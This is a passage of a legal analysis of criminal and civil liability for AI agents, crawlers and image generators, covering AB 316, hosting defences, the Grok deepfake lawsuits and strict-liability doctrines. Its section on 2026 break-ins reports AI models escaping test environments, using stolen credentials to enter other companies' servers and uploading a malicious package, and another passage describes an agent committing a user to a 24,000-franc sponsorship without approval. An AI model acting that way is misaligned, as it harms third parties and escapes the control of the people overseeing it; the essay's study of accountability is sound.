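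This framework is a sensible guide to gathering evidence, and it would help investigators with the crawler. A design document that told engineers to collect every image they could and leave out the filter would be more revealing than anything in the crawler's code. The framework is less useful for proving criminal knowledge. Mukherjee and Chang say that a developer has "constructive knowledge" of risks that its system flagged, which means only that it should have known about them. As with an unread alert, that falls short of actual knowledge. They also suggest that developers should answer for risks described in a model's training data. A large language model's training data covers almost every danger, so on that view nearly every risk would be foreseeable.

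The most serious limitation of the operational agency framework is that it assigns no fault when an AI does something a reasonable developer could not have predicted and weak safeguards did not contribute. Its proponents accept this as fair protection for careful developers, and they are probably right. But it leaves the responsibility gap open in the only cases where the gap is real.

### The 2026 break-ins

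In 2026 four AI companies disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computers during tests. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the first disclosure, in July. Its system escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It was looking for information it needed for its task. OpenAI called the behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented". Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that let one of its models reach the internet and hack another company, and Google made a similar disclosure.

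Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

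"Reckless" describes the models here, but a court would need to find fault in a person. The closest human equivalent is a security tester whose employer says the target is a replica when it is actually another company's server. The tester might be careless to ignore signs that the server was real, but would not be intentionally breaking into another company's system. Neither would an employer who honestly believed the target was a replica.

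Whether a person directed the act matters under the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because its central offence applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that there was no sign that the companies had directed their agents to enter other networks. He expected it to be "pretty hard" to attribute an agent's own intention to the company.

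Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, said that the Justice Department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and might make an example of one if an escaped agent did substantial damage. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to cause damage recklessly, but only for someone who first accessed the computer intentionally and without authorisation. Prosecutors would therefore have to find another statute or persuade a court that the company had intended the access. Sid Mody, another former cybercrime prosecutor, thought that the law could "go a bunch of different ways".

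Serving officials sounded cautious about prosecuting. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That standard is narrower than the law's, since many federal crimes require only knowledge, not intent. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke the criminal law. By 24 September, the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation.

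The White House had also issued an executive order, citing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, that directed prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers or further other crimes. That description fits Krook's criminal user much better than a company whose test went wrong. An executive order can set priorities for prosecutors, but it cannot create a crime or remove the need to prove intent.

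The disclosures should make it harder for companies to claim that they did not foresee a similar incident. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. Before July, a developer might have said that it had never seen this particular system escape a test environment. A developer that now repeats such a test without checking the internet connection is taking a known risk, and if it avoids checking because it expects to find a problem, prosecutors could argue wilful blindness.

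If a deployer learns that its agent has brought back stolen records or an illegal image, it can no longer call a second incident of the same kind unforeseeable, though it may still not know about the second file. Writing in December, Rossini (2026) found in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps in liability for agents remained, especially for model developers.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

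A California law, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars one version of the responsibility-gap argument in civil cases. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers every party in the supply chain, so a deployer cannot use this defence even if another company developed the model.

Suppose the research agent finds a stolen customer list and publishes it in a report, and one of the customers sues the deployer for negligence in California. Under AB 316, the deployer cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that it took reasonable care, or raise defences based on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The customer must still prove negligence. The deployer may therefore win if nobody could have foreseen the publication, but it will have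 to explain what it did to prevent such an accident.

AB 316 does not help a prosecutor, because a criminal defendant does not need a special defence that the AI acted autonomously. The state has to prove the defendant's own fault, and the agent's autonomy may be one reason the state cannot do so.

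## Developers and hosts: when a service answers for what it delivers

AB 316 stops a company from blaming its AI, but the company may still have an older defense, that it only carried or stored someone else's data. Email services and web hosts deliver illegal material every day, and legal systems usually protect them because they handle too much data to inspect and did not choose any of it. If they were liable for every file, they would have to read their customers' messages or refuse anything doubtful.

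The protection therefore applies only if the company had no part in choosing the material and, where it stores data for others, did not know the material was illegal. AI services often fail the first condition, because an agent chooses which pages to fetch and an image generator makes the picture it delivers.

### The conditions in section 46B

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 spells out such conditions in a new section 46B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. They protect internet companies only against a charge under section 46A, the CSAM-generator offence, which is probably not yet in force. Regulations from 2002 give similar protection against older charges. Section 46B covers three activities:

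- **Carrying.** A company may transmit data that a user provides if it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or modify the data. It may keep copies only automatically, briefly and for the purpose of that transmission.
- **Caching.** A company may keep temporary copies to speed up delivery to other users who ask for the same data. It must not modify them, and it must promptly remove them once it knows that the original has gone or that a court or public authority has ordered removal.
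- **Hosting.** A company may store data from a user who is not under its authority or control. It must not know on arrival that the data is or contains a CSAM generator, and it must promptly remove the data or block access once it does know.

The Act defines "internet service provider" to include any service available over the internet, so a firm that runs a cloud agent can qualify. Suppose a user asks such an agent to find a free image model for a travel blog, and the agent downloads one that a stranger has secretly adapted to produce CSAM. The table compares the agent with an email service that passes on the same file.

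| Condition for a carrier | Email service | Cloud agent that finds the file itself |
|---|---|---|
| A user of the service provided the data | Met by the sender | Probably not met, because the stranger does not use the agent service |
| The company did not start the transmission | Met, because the sender did | Doubtful, because the user set the task but the agent requested the file |
| The company did not choose the recipient | Met, because the sender did | Probably met, because the file goes to the user's own session |
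| The company did not select or modify the data | Met | Not met, because the agent picked this model from many |
| Any stored copy is automatic and brief | Met while the message is in transit | Not met if the file stays in the workspace after the task |

The company could reply that the agent is only the user's proxy. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) takes this view of web access, arguing that an agent should have the same access rights as the person it represents, even though that person may never visit the pages. If so, the user started the download and selected the file, and the company did no more than a browser maker does. This reply is convincing when the user types an exact address, but much less so when the user gives a vague task, because the company's model then selects the file, which the section forbids a carrier to do.

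The caching and hosting rules don't protect the agent either. The caching rule covers copies kept for other users, but the agent keeps its browser cache to speed up its own later visits. The hosting rule would cover a file that the user uploaded, but nobody uploaded this one to the service. The crawler's operator is in the same position, because its pictures aren't supplied by users.

If the company lost this protection, a prosecutor would still have to prove the offence, and the company could still use the defences to section 46A.

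### The European and American shields

The EU's Digital Services Act has the same three categories, in Articles 4 to 6. A host loses protection if it has actual knowledge of illegal content and does not act quickly to remove it. In a claim for damages, it can also lose protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. The Act's preamble largely settles the argument about statistical knowledge for hosts, since it states that a host does not have actual knowledge merely because it is generally aware that people use its service to store illegal content.

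The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. A host does not lose protection just because it voluntarily searches for illegal content. The second rule partly addresses the worry that scanning only creates evidence against the firm that does it.

The developer that keeps the research agent's screenshots can reasonably claim to be a host, since the deployer sent them. But the Act defines hosting as storage at the customer's request, and a developer keeps an abuse-monitoring log for its own purposes. Section 46B does not mention a request, so its wording is slightly better for the developer.

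*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) applies the EU hosting rule to a service that stores the pictures it generates. It concludes that the people responsible for the service are not criminally liable for storing an illegal picture if they don't actually know about it, or if they act without delay once they do. This assumes that a generated picture counts as the user's data, even though the user may have supplied only a sentence.

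In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". American courts have long held that a service keeps this protection even after someone tells it about unlawful content. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports a recent case in which users accused Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe while it offered many cryptocurrency scam apps. In September 2026, a federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred the claims, although the plaintiffs may amend them.

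Section 230 does not apply to federal criminal law or intellectual property claims, so it would not protect a developer from a federal CSAM charge or the crawler's operator from a photographer's copyright claim. The Take It Down Act also requires the removal of non-consensual intimate images on request, a duty that has been enforceable since May 2026.

Lawyers disagree about whether Section 230 covers what an AI model generates. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider. A generator produces a new picture, which looks like creation. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it does not protect generative AI. The opposing argument is that the user supplies the idea and perhaps a photograph, while the model is a neutral tool that recombines other people's material.

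Courts often ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. A generator that only brightens the colours of an illegal picture at a user's request adds nothing to its illegality. But if a user uploads an ordinary portrait and the generator sexualises it, the generator has supplied the unlawful part, even though the user asked for it. The developer's position is weaker still in the image pipeline example, because the retailer supplied innocent product descriptions and the generator added everything illegal in the picture.

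### What Grok produced

The largest dispute over generated material concerns Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in February 2026, and the same group owns the social network X. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI built Grok into X in December 2024. Paying users could tag Grok in a post, ask it to edit a picture and get the result in a public reply. A year later, image generation opened to everyone on X, and many users asked Grok to undress people in ordinary photographs.

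Grok generated and posted 4.4 million images in nine days, and at least 41% of them were sexualised images of women, according to New York Times figures cited by the North Carolina Department of Justice. That is at least 1.8 million sexualised images, or more than 8,000 an hour. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action From xAI* (2026) cites a separate analysis that found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one day.

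Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of CSAM images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated this figure from a sample. It is not a count of images that a court has found illegal.

xAI restricted the feature on 8 January 2026. Virginia's attorney general alleges that people could still produce abusive images after the company limited some functions to paying users. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reports findings that Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when users said that the subjects had not consented.

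By early December 2026, none of the main proceedings had produced a decision on whether the company was responsible.

| Proceeding | Began in 2026 | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| California attorney general's investigation | 14 January | The state had not sued when Virginia and Oregon did |
| Investigation by Ofcom, the UK regulator | January | Ofcom is deciding whether X met its duties on illegal content |
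| European Commission investigation | January | Open |
| *Doe v. xAI*, a proposed class action | 23 January | Proceeding in California, with rulings only on procedure |
| Proposed class action for children | March | The plaintiffs have added Stability AI as a defendant |
| Proposed class action by an abuse survivor | 26 August | Undecided |
| Virginia and Oregon lawsuits | 23 November | Undecided |

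French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, according to a March report in Le Monde that Vergnolle cites.

Very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks of their services, and a platform can break that duty even if it is not liable for a particular picture. The European investigation therefore does not depend on whether X counts as a host. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that it classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item" in one of them. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it in the reports.

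### *Doe v. xAI* and the company's defence

Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) opened *Doe v. xAI* in the federal court in San Jose. The lead plaintiff, a woman from South Carolina, posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January. According to Hendrix's *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (2026), she found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges xAI knew the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from the demand for such images.

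The case now has four plaintiffs. Three used X and say they reported the altered pictures to it. The fourth is not alleged to be an X user. She says her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a minor, and nobody shared those on X. Her claim therefore concerns only what Grok made for a private user, while the other three claims also concern publication on X.

The judge has twice let the plaintiffs keep their names secret. xAI then asked the court to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and to move it to Texas, relying on X's terms of service. The judge refused both requests on 28 September, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports.

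Two other class actions also challenge how models were trained and licensed. Lieff Cabraser (2026), the firm representing the children, alleges that xAI also profited by licensing its technology to other companies' apps. The firm's amended complaint accuses xAI of obstructing a police investigation, and Stability AI of releasing models trained on CSAM without adequate safeguards. In the August case, a survivor of childhood abuse alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse and then on Grok's own output, according to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images*.

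xAI blames its users. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports that in July the company sued a man over sexualised images of adults and children. On the day Virginia and Oregon sued, X's safety team said that X and Grok prohibit such images, that users had deliberately got round the safeguards, and that the company had since strengthened them.

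This defence may well show that the users did wrong, but that does not clear the company. The defence would be most persuasive if getting round the safeguards took skill and persistence, but the plaintiffs say that users simply typed instructions such as "Remove her clothes".

xAI would also struggle to present itself as a carrier or host. Grok altered the photographs, which a carrier may not do. When Grok posted the result from its own account, the publisher was a program under the group's control, whereas both section 46B and the EU rule protect the storage of data from users outside the host's control. X has a better claim to protection for pictures that users downloaded and posted themselves, at least until someone reported them.

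Virginia and Oregon avoid much of this argument by suing under consumer protection law. Both states accuse Musk's AI companies of misleading the public about Grok's safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Oregon also claims that offering the tool with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, which resembles a product liability claim. Penalties can reach $2,500 per wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon.

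The claim about safety promises looks much like the one that failed against Google. The important difference is that strangers wrote the scam apps, whereas Grok generated the pictures. That difference would largely stop mattering if a court held that Section 230 covers generated output.

Some legislators have banned AI "nudification" tools outright. An EU ban took effect in the first week of December. Minnesota's ban began on 1 August, with fines of up to $500,000, and xAI failed to block it, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) criticizes both sides and argues that Minnesota drafted its law too broadly.

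### When a developer helps with a user's crime

A developer without a legal shield may still be liable only for aiding someone else's wrongdoing. Two unanimous Supreme Court rulings make aiding hard to prove in the United States. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting it. They said the companies knew the group used their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Court rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user and had not consciously taken part in the attack. It left open whether a supplier could be liable for providing routine services in an unusual way, or for selling especially dangerous goods.

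*Cox v. Sony* (2026) concerned a broadband provider whose customers shared music illegally. Over two years, Cox received at least 163,148 infringement notices and cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

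On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a company is liable for contributing to copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that this intent can be shown only by proving that the company induced the infringement or that its service is tailored to it. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept other routes to liability open, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

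Both were civil cases, and *Cox* interprets copyright law, so neither directly decides when a developer aids a CSAM offence. They still suggest that knowing some customers will misuse a general-purpose generator is not enough to make its developer liable. Someone suing xAI would do better to argue inducement. The Washington State Attorney General notes that xAI marketed Grok's permissiveness, and 35 attorneys general warned that the ability to make non-consensual images "appears to be a feature, not a bug". Showing that Grok is tailored to abuse would be harder, because people use it for many other purposes.

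These rulings may not protect xAI for a more basic reason. Grok produced the pictures itself, while Cox only provided internet access to the customers who copied the songs. A court could treat xAI as the maker, in which case the rules on helpers would not matter.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues reach a different view of who the maker is under German law. They conclude that when a user deliberately generates CSAM, the user is the main offender and the person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the offence. German criminal law punishes only individuals, so for a company this person would usually be its legal representative. The conclusions are based on scenarios written by two computer scientists, who varied features such as the model's purpose, its filters and whether it stores results. Two public prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed the scenarios separately and then resolved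 their disagreements.

The developer's liability depends on intent, and negligence is not enough. But German law recognises conditional intent, which covers a person who foresees a result and accepts it. Several features of a service can therefore become evidence:

- **Filters.** State-of-the-art moderation makes aiding unlikely, while weak or missing moderation may show that the developer accepted the risk. The filters must be in place when the user gets access to the model, which for a downloadable model means the moment of download.
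- **Nudity.** A stated purpose that includes nudity can help to prove intent.
- **Modified models.** If another firm adapts the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last.
- **Sharing and selling.** A developer that knowingly lets users share CSAM may be aiding its distribution. One that knowingly sells it in a package of users' data may be a main offender.

The study also finds that banning CSAM in the terms of use does not protect a developer and may count against it, because the ban shows that the developer foresaw the risk. That is fair if the developer does nothing to enforce the ban. Otherwise the ban is weak evidence, since careful and careless developers both write such bans, and a developer can foresee misuse without accepting it.

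Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise developers to host their models rather than release them for download, because a host can update its filters and cut off offenders. But a host also learns more about what its users do, and that knowledge can trigger duties to act. A developer that released a downloadable model with good filters might never find out what its users did with it. The advice makes sense for preventing abuse, but a developer that cared only about its own legal risk might not follow it.

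German law could be much harsher on developers than *Cox*. Suppose a company knows its generator often produces CSAM and keeps running it without decent filters. An American claim modelled on *Cox* might fail if the company neither encouraged the abuse nor built the service for it, but in Germany the same facts could prove conditional intent. Steffen Herbold, who led the study, doubted in January that limiting Grok's image tool to paying users was enough, according to the University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?* (2026).

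None of this helps much with the image pipeline's first illegal picture. German law treats aiding as a crime only if the person aided intentionally committed an offence, and the retailer only wanted pictures of its products. *Taamneh* and *Cox* also concern help with somebody else's wrongdoing. If the retailer did nothing wrong, the developer can't be liable for aiding it, and a prosecutor would have to show that the developer itself committed the offence.

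## Liability without proof of knowledge

Most of the charges discussed so far would fail for the image pipeline's first night, because nobody knew it was about to produce an illegal picture. Lawmakers can avoid that result by changing what a prosecutor or claimant has to prove. They have long done so for impure food and defective products, and several writers want similar rules for AI.

People use "strict liability" for at least five different rules, and an argument for one of them is often a poor argument for another.

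| Rule | What the other side must prove | How a blameless defendant can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute liability | The forbidden act or situation | Hardly ever |
| Strict liability on one element | The act, and fault on the other elements | By defeating the case on another element |
| Reverse burden | The act, and usually some awareness | By proving innocence on a stated point |
| Vicarious liability | A wrong by someone the defendant answers for, such as an employee | By showing that the person did no wrong or was not doing their job |
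| Strict civil liability | Harm or infringement, and sometimes a defect | By disproving one of these, or using a specific defence |

Gillespie explains that under English law, a person who looks at an indecent photograph and honestly mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult has no defence to possessing it. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *X-Citement* that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the performer was a minor. Gillespie considers the English rule harsh and would allow a defence of reasonable belief.

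Vicarious liability does little to fill a responsibility gap, because it holds one person liable for another person's wrong, and an AI agent is not a person. Copyright is a better example of liability without fault. In the United States, a photographer can sue over a copy even if the copier did not know it was infringing. The minimum statutory award is normally $750 for each registered work, or $200 if the copier had no reason to suspect infringement. A crawler that copied 1,000 such photographs could cost its operator at least $200,000, unless the copying was fair use.

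California's bar on blaming the AI, AB 316, does not belong in the table, because a claimant suing for negligence must still prove it.

### The bookseller who had not read the book

Eleazer Smith, a Los Angeles bookseller, sold a pulp novel he had never read, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Smith v. California*. A city ordinance made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a bookshop. The California courts held that prosecutors did not have to prove that the bookseller knew what was in the book, and Smith received a 30-day jail sentence.

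In *Smith v. California* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a bookseller's conviction. Justice Brennan accepted that states can create some crimes without a fault element, such as food laws that hold a distributor liable however careful it was. The Constitution doesn't specifically prevent a state from making food distributors inspect everything they sell. But a bookseller who is liable for every book will tend to stock only the books he has inspected, so the public will lose access to lawful books as well as obscene ones.

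The Court also answered the objection that booksellers would lie about what they knew. A jury can infer knowledge from the circumstances, even if nobody saw the bookseller reading the book.

Smith could have read part of his stock, whereas the crawler's operator could never look through a billion pictures. However, the Court was protecting the public's access to books, and a firm that collects pictures only to train its own model does not stop anyone else from seeing the ones it discards. The Court's reasoning is more persuasive for a search engine, or for an agent that fetches pages for its users.

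The Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that CSAM laws must include some fault element. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it accepted recklessness as enough for a state possession offence. American legislators could therefore make a reckless crawler operator liable, even though the current federal offence requires knowledge.

*Smith* may leave room for an even lower standard. The Court expressly left open whether a state could, in some circumstances, require a bookseller to investigate further or to explain why he had not. A law that required operators to check files from a source they had been warned about might therefore survive. Justice Black, who agreed with the result, thought the ruling protected booksellers very little, because a city could add a few words about knowledge to its ordinance and continue jailing them.

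### Parcels and farmhouses

English courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so they have dealt with the same problem by interpreting statutes. In 1966 a police officer stopped Reginald Warner's van and found 20,000 amphetamine tablets in a box. Warner had collected two parcels from a café and said he had assumed both contained scent. The trial judge told the jury that control of the box was enough to convict him, and that his ignorance of its contents could only reduce his sentence. He was sentenced to two years in prison.

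In *Warner v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968), the House of Lords, then the highest court, classed drug possession as an absolute offence. Yet a majority held that people do not possess things they do not know exist. Accepting a parcel normally implies accepting its contents, but the recipient can rebut that inference by showing they were completely mistaken about what kind of thing was inside. Mistaking one drug for another is not enough. The inference also stands if the recipient suspected something was wrong, or had the right to open the parcel and did not do so at the first opportunity. The judges upheld Warner's conviction because they thought a properly instructed jury would still have convicted him.

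So even an "absolute" offence of possession required some awareness, because the judges held that the word "possession" implied it. The rule about opening the parcel at the first opportunity is practical for a van driver with two boxes. A crawler's operator also has the right to open every file, but inspecting a billion of them would take decades.

The following January, the same court decided the case of Stephanie Sweet, a teacher who rented out rooms in an Oxfordshire farmhouse and visited occasionally to collect rent. While she was away, police found evidence that people had smoked cannabis there. Magistrates accepted that she had known nothing about it, but fined her £25 for being "concerned in the management" of premises used for smoking cannabis.

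The prosecution argued that the law was meant to pressure thoughtless landlords. It said a strict rule would catch a few innocent people, whom courts could discharge without a penalty, but a looser rule would let many guilty people escape.

In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), the House of Lords quashed the conviction of a landlady whose lodgers had smoked cannabis in their rooms. Lord Reid said that when a criminal statute does not mention fault, courts must presume that Parliament meant to require it. Parliament can override the presumption, but judges should be slow to find that it has done so for a truly criminal offence, because a conviction carries a stigma and obvious injustice damages confidence in the law. He added that even the greatest vigilance could not stop lodgers from smoking cannabis in private. The House of Lords reaffirmed the presumption in *B. (A Minor) v DPP* (2000).

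If Parliament created an offence of operating an agent that downloads illegal material and did not mention fault, a court would probably start from *Sweet*. The landlady in that case could choose her tenants but could not watch every room, and a deployer can similarly choose an agent but cannot watch everything it does. The comparison is weaker if the deployer could install a cheap filter, because a landlady has no equivalent short of spying on her tenants.

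Lord Reid also described two compromises between requiring full proof of fault and requiring none. Parliament could make the accused prove they were not at fault, or it could require gross negligence. Lord Pearce had suggested the first approach for drugs in *Warner*. Parliament used it in 1988 for indecent photographs of children.

### What a crawler's operator could prove

Once the prosecution has proved possession of an indecent photograph of a child under section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988, the operator's best defence is that they had not seen the photograph and had no cause to suspect it was indecent. The operator must prove both parts and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. This is heavier than an evidential burden, which requires the accused only to point to some evidence for a defence, which the prosecution must then disprove.

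The Court of Appeal has read one part of the defence generously. *Possession of prohibited images of children* (Antoniou, 2013) describes a defendant, Collier, whose videotapes and discs held both adult pornography and illegal images. He admitted having cause to suspect that they contained indecent photographs, but not that any showed children. The court held that he could still use the defence. A firm that crawls adult websites therefore does not lose the defence just because it expected sexual images.

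Making the accused prove anything, known as a reverse burden, is in tension with the presumption of innocence. Antoniou explains that European human rights law allows limited exceptions if they serve a legitimate aim and are proportionate. It also matters that the prosecution still has to prove the main elements of the offence. A common reason for a reverse burden is that the accused knows the facts better than the police. This is usually true of a man with a video on his phone, but much less true of a crawler's operator, which may know no more than the police about what any given file shows.

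The operator could probably prove the first part of the defence, that it had not seen the illegal picture, since nobody looks at the pictures. A court would have to decide whose viewing counts as the company's. The rule oddly favours a firm that never checks anything, because an engineer who checked a random sample for quality might have seen the illegal picture.

The second part depends on what the operator had been told, and about which source.

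| What happened before the charge | Could the operator prove it had no cause to suspect? |
|---|---|
| It crawled ordinary websites, filtered the files and received no warnings | Probably |
| It crawled the same websites without a filter and received no warnings | Quite possibly, but a jury might be sceptical |
| A reviewer confirmed illegal files from one site, and the picture came from that site | Very unlikely |
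| It kept no record of where the picture came from | Difficult, even if it did nothing wrong |

The last row follows from the burden of proof. In an American prosecution, missing records might leave a reasonable doubt about what the operator knew, and the operator would then be acquitted. In England, the operator could be unable to prove its defence without those records.

The section's other two defences do not suit a crawler. The one for unrequested photographs fails because a crawler requests every file on its operator's behalf. The research agent has the same problem, because it requested the page that contained the planted image. The retailer has a better argument, since its software requested a picture of a product and received something else. It would also have to show that it did not keep the picture for an unreasonable time. Gillespie notes that this defence effectively works only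 once per picture, because anyone who knowingly opens it again "makes" a new copy.

The remaining defence is a legitimate reason for having the photograph. Whether a reason is legitimate is a question of fact, so the accused's own belief does not settle it. In *Atkins*, an academic said he had been doing research, and the magistrate did not believe him. A firm that wanted to train a commercial model could not assume that a court would accept its reason either.

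### Software under Europe's new product rules

Civil law imposes liability without fault much more freely than criminal law does, because the usual result is compensation, not punishment. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and expressly treats software as a product. Under the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules unless they are substantially modified or updated, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). Developers change their agents so often that many older products may soon come under the new rules.

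A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. If a manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

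Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data, with exclusions for property and data used professionally. Injury includes psychological harm if it is medically recognised.

Suppose the research agent puts the planted image in its report, and the user is diagnosed with trauma after seeing it. The user could sue the agent's manufacturer and argue that people are entitled to expect a filter. Disgust or shock alone would not be enough. If the agent instead published a stolen customer list, the customers could not claim under the Directive for their loss of privacy alone. Because the retailer is a company, it could not claim under the Directive at all.

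A person shown in one of the crawler's illegal pictures might suffer psychological harm on learning that the copy exists. The Directive treats a firm that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, so the operator is not automatically excluded. The claimant would still have to show that the crawler was defective and that this particular copy caused the harm, which would be hard if nobody had ever viewed it. The picture is not the defective product, because the Directive does not treat information as a product.

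Manufacturers can avoid liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would not help the maker of a browser agent much, since developers already know that intruders tamper with websites. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for it.

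The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have kept the requirement of fault, although people sometimes describe it as strict liability for AI. It was meant to help claimants prove their cases by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and completed the withdrawal later that year. Someone whose data an agent leaks must therefore rely on data protection law or on national rules, most of which require fault.

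### Arguments for an objective standard

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" in the title of a 2024 article. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, a test that makes little sense for software. If the law still requires intent, a business can reduce its liability by replacing an employee with a program. Ayres and Balkin would instead judge conduct by objective standards and hold the people and companies behind the AI responsible for meeting them.

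An objective standard does not have to be strict. Negligence is objective because it compares the defendant's conduct with a reasonable person's, but a careful defendant is not liable. The argument about replacing employees mainly supports treating deployers of agents the same as employers. If a human researcher had opened the tampered rental site, the employer would not ordinarily have been liable for an unforeseeable accident. It is hard to see why the deployer of an agent should be worse off, unless agents make such accidents more frequent or more serious.

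In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would apply strict product liability more selectively, to "autonomous drift", in which an agent changes its own intermediate goals or takes unapproved steps without checking with the user. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao classes this case as collaboration, in which the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, and asks whether the user ever accepted the means.

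The boundary between these categories is hard to apply to a browser agent, which takes hundreds of steps without asking for approval. If every unapproved step were drift, the developer would be strictly liable for ordinary browsing. If drift is judged by the goal instead, the research agent did not drift, because it opened a rental site to compare rental prices.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that human and machine contributions can be so entangled that no court could separate them. They would replace the search for a cause with strict-liability or no-fault schemes for whole enterprises or sectors. This could help when a user and an agent have revised a plan together over several days. It is less useful for the crawler, where it is clear who ran the software and the only difficulty is that nobody knew what it had collected.

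Gabriel Weil, another American law professor, makes the broadest argument for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In a negligence case, a court usually asks whether the defendant failed to take an identifiable precaution. The best precaution might be one that nobody has invented yet, or a decision not to release the system. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to consider both. Weil would also require insurance and allow punitive damages for conduct that risked a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. He is mainly concerned with disasters far larger than an illegal file in a cache, but his argument about precautions applies at any scale.

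### When a careful firm should stop

The choice of liability rule affects what a firm does. Suppose a company's crawler earns $250,000 a year before safety and liability costs. Without a filter, it causes expected harm of $500,000. A filter and the staff to run it cost $200,000 and reduce the expected harm to $100,000.

| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings before these costs | $250,000 | $250,000 |
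| Cost of the filter | $0 | $200,000 |
| Expected harm to others | $500,000 | $100,000 |
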